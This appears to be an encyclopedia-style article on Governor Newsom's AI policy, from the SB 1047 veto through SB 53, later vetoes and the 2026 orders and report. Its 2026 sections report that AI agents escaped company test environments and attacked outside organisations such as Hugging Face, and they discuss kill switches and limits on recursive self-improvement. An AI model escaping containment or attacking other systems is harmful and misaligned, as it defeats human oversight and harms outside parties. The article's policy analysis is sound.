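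Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, emphasized Newsom's ambition, saying that for someone considering a presidential run, angering a lot of technology donors was "a scary thing". Ordinary voters gave Newsom less reason to worry. In a poll that the AI Policy Institute and Ball worded together, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, though few people were likely to base their vote on it. If ambition did influence Newsom, he was probably thinking of donors and party leaders.

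Newsom's office denied that he had chosen the industry over the public. "It's not a binary choice," his spokesperson Bob Salladay told White and Korte, pointing to the AI bills Newsom had signed that month. Newsom had made the same argument a day before the veto, when he turned down the second driverless-truck bill and called the choice between protecting workers and leading in technology a "false binary".

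If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he feared for California's AI industry, he had already given that reason in May, and his warning was an early sign of the veto. The warning matters less if lobbying led to the veto, because much of the pressure came later. Start-up founders confronted Wiener at an event in July, OpenAI sent its letter in August, and Pelosi came out against the bill late in the session. In that case, Newsom was open to the industry's arguments in May but could still have signed the bill.

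## Newsom and AI regulation after the veto

For almost two years after the veto, Newsom signed moderate AI laws and rejected stricter ones, much as he had in 2024. In September 2026, after AI systems broke out of company tests and attacked outside computers, he began calling for measures he had vetoed. By November his administration was proposing some measures that were not in SB 1047.

### The expert group

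When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts what the state should do instead. Two of them, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, had shared the stage with him at the summit. The third was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Li had already criticised regulation by model size, so the choice of experts seemed unpromising for supporters of a similar bill.

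The group released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill and left out AI's effects on jobs. It described its approach as "trust but verify", under which companies would disclose more about their data, security and testing, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who evaluate models. It also favoured a system for reporting serious incidents, because even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent all of them.

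Two of the eight principles set out by Newsom's own experts conflicted with part of his case against SB 1047, though the experts never said so. At Dreamforce he had contrasted "demonstrable" risks with "hypothetical" ones. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence-based policy "incorporates not only observed harms" but also prediction, including modelling and simulation, which would allow a state to act before a disaster. Newsom had also objected to regulating models by size, but the group called thresholds, including those based on computing power, "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised the state to keep revising them.

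Newsom thanked them anyway. In a statement (Governor of California, 2025), he said California should nurture AI "with the safety of Californians at the top of mind".

### SB 53

Wiener drew on the group's work for his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to those developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

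These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to a later bill analysis by the California State Assembly. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill. Internal use matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to life. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

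SB 53 mostly requires developers to explain how they are addressing the risk of a catastrophe and then to do what they described, whereas SB 1047 required them to take reasonable care to prevent one. The California State Assembly noted another difference in its analysis of an earlier draft, which required developers to disclose information about their ability to shut a model down but not to maintain that ability. The same draft included annual outside audits, as the expert group had advised, but legislators removed them before the bill reached Newsom.

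Newsom said SB 53 struck the right balance between protecting the public and letting the AI industry thrive. That was consistent with his May 2024 warning against over-regulating AI. Signing the bill was harder to reconcile with his message vetoing SB 1047, which objected to regulating by size. SB 53 also regulates by size, and a small company with a dangerous specialised model escapes most of it. If the size test had been his decisive objection in 2024, he should have objected again. He probably signed SB 53 because it is much less demanding than SB 1047.

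### The vetoes of October 2025

Two weeks later Newsom vetoed two other prominent AI bills. SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have restricted how employers used automated systems in decisions such as discipline and firing, and required them to notify workers. Newsom agreed that these systems could harm workers, but objected that the bill imposed notice requirements even on businesses using harmless tools, instead of addressing specific kinds of misuse.

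AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging a child to self-harm. Newsom supported the aim but thought the restrictions were so broad that they might effectively ban the chatbots for minors, who would have to live with AI when they grew up. He signed a milder bill, SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

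As with SB 1047, he objected to rules that would restrict harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones. He had not explained what he meant by over-regulation in his May 2024 warning, but by the end of 2025 he had raised this objection fairly consistently when vetoing AI bills.

Newsom's views had changed little by March 2026, when he said, "I'm not a 'doomer'," a common label for people who expect AI to end in disaster. According to the California Governor's Office, he signed an executive order that month to explore stricter standards for AI companies that sell to the state. Companies could avoid any such standards by not selling to the state.

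### The order of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that this was one of several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attacked other organisations. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that the technology could "kill all humans". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea.

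Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI in the second week of September. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan wrote the bills, eleven months after Newsom had vetoed earlier bills of theirs. The Legislature had begun work on both before the summer's attacks, so the attacks did not inspire the bills, but they may have made Newsom more willing to sign.

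His executive order of 18 September was a direct response. He told state agencies to implement the two laws faster and to convene experts on four possible changes to state law, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). The first would place independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Another would have such evaluators verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already had to file. The agencies were also to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, which evaluators would test regularly, and a wider definition of the incidents companies must report, to include a loss of control like the Hugging Face attack.

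Kuang called this a "change of tune", since SB 1047 had also included outside audits and a shutdown requirement. But an executive order cannot impose these duties on companies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported that the order required experts to consider a shutoff but did not yet require one.

The new panel consisted of Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. It included none of the three leaders of the 2025 group. In *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), Nelson said the question was "not whether to govern AI,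 but how". Hadfield, who had reviewed the draft of the 2025 report, called the need for independent oversight "urgent".

Newsom also returned to the subjects of his 2025 vetoes. On 10 September he signed 13 bills to protect children from technology. At the end of the month he signed protections for workers that *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) described as the first in the nation. CalMatters reported that organised labour got only some of what it had demanded.

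### The November report

Newsom's administration published the resulting 85-page report on 18 November. It proposed that the state set minimum safety standards for AI companies and that independent organisations test models during training and after release. Companies would have to show that they could shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The state could also limit "recursive self-improvement". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) defined this as AI designing its own successor without human input. The concern is that each model could help build a more capable one faster than people could check the results. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

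Khari Johnson of CalMatters also reported, in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), republished by the local news site Lost Coast Outpost, that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days under SB 53. The state would license the independent evaluators and could revoke the licence of any evaluator that lost its independence or expertise.

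That independence may be hard to protect. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because the auditors wanted more work from them. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the report but noted that the panel left the Legislature to decide who would select the evaluators and who would pay them.

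The proposals are stricter on several points than SB 1047, which left developers to write their own safety protocols and hire their own auditors. That bill also gave state officials no power to order a shutdown and put no cap on self-improving AI.

The panel also wants baseline standards for all developers, which would partly address Newsom's earlier objection about dangerous small models. The auditing nonprofit AVERI also welcomed a recommendation to classify any company that spends heavily on AI research as a "large" developer, whatever its revenue. That would close a gap in SB 53, which lets a company with a powerful model but little revenue avoid the main duties.

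### The order announced in December

On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week, Kate Wolffe of CalMatters reported in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). The order would let agencies prepare to enforce AI safety laws that he expected the Legislature to pass within months. He said four legislators had drafted bills based on the November report, but he did not name them. Wolffe noted that McNerney had proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and that Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill to pace AI development.

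As of 5 December, Newsom had not issued the order, and the week he had named had not yet arrived. The order can only prepare agencies for laws that do not yet exist, and his successor could cancel it.

In September, Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session. He told the audience in December that this was still the ideal route because the laws could take effect immediately. But the new Legislature is to be sworn in on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra is more likely to decide whether to call one. Asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, Newsom said he was doing his job and that there was "no time to waste."

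Becerra has become more supportive of the plans. In September, during the campaign, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning, he called the November report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to work quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His full statement, in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), does not mention a cap on self-improving AI. He also said California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but "does not yet have the strongest". Two months earlier, Newsom had called the state's framework the strongest in the nation.

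### Why Newsom's position changed

Newsom's explanation is that the danger had become clearer. He cited the Hugging Face attack in September, and the November announcement referred to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their tests. This fits what he said in 2024, when he asked for evidence and conceded that the state might need rules on catastrophic risk. Jason Elliott, who had told the summit that California must defend its lead, now says positions should evolve with the technology.

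The incidents are good evidence for two measures he has endorsed, wider incident reporting and a reliable way to stop a model. They are weaker evidence for a third, a cap on AI that designs its own successors. His office still describes such AI as a "potentially dangerous scenario", and in 2024 he would probably have called the risk hypothetical. He now seems willing to act on forecasts as well as past harm, as his first expert group had recommended.

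Kuang's explanation, growing public alarm, is hard to separate from Newsom's because the same attacks supplied the evidence and frightened the public. The industry's position had also changed. At the summit, Newsom had remarked that inventors were asking for regulation, and in September 2026 he complained of federal inaction "when AI CEOs themselves are begging for regulation". With Amodei calling for a slowdown, Newsom could support strict rules and still claim to be listening to the industry.

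Presidential ambition could also have affected Newsom's tone. Kuang called him a likely contender in 2028, and Newsom promoted the November report on a visit to Washington. His announcements repeatedly attack Donald Trump and present California's laws as a model for the country. But some people also used ambition to explain the veto. It can explain both decisions only if the politically useful choice changed from avoiding a fight with technology donors in 2024 to responding to a frightened public in 2026. That is plausible, but it makes ambition hard to test as a separate cause. The timing suggests that the incidents mattered too, because Newsom was already a prospective candidate when he vetoed the 2025 bills.

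Newsom's general concern about AI risks was consistent, but his position on particular measures changed. In 2023, he ordered agencies to study catastrophic risks. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, he signed SB 896, which expanded the state's work on AI threats to infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties (Governor of California, 2024). In the veto message, he also accepted the need for safety protocols. But the bill he vetoed included a shutdown requirement and mandatory audits, and two years later he asked for recommendations on how to require both.

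A more sceptical reading is that Newsom's public statements have changed more than the laws he signs. He has still not signed a law as demanding as SB 1047, and the strictest proposals came two months before he leaves office, so Becerra will have to deal with any opposition from companies. Newsom did sign SB 813 and AB 1405, which his office described as setting up a system of independent checks, but the call to make such checks mandatory came from the November panel.

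Critics disagree about whether Newsom regulates AI too much or too little. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, criticised him in *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules*. Labour leaders and safety advocates have long thought him too close to the industry, and they can point to his vetoes of SB 1047 and SB 7. Some safety advocates have warmed to him since November. Jay Shooster of the advocacy group Citizen Safe AI wrote, in a comment that Newsom's office selected for publication, that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if he got the recommendations into law. Whether they become law now depends mostly on Becerra and the new Legislature.
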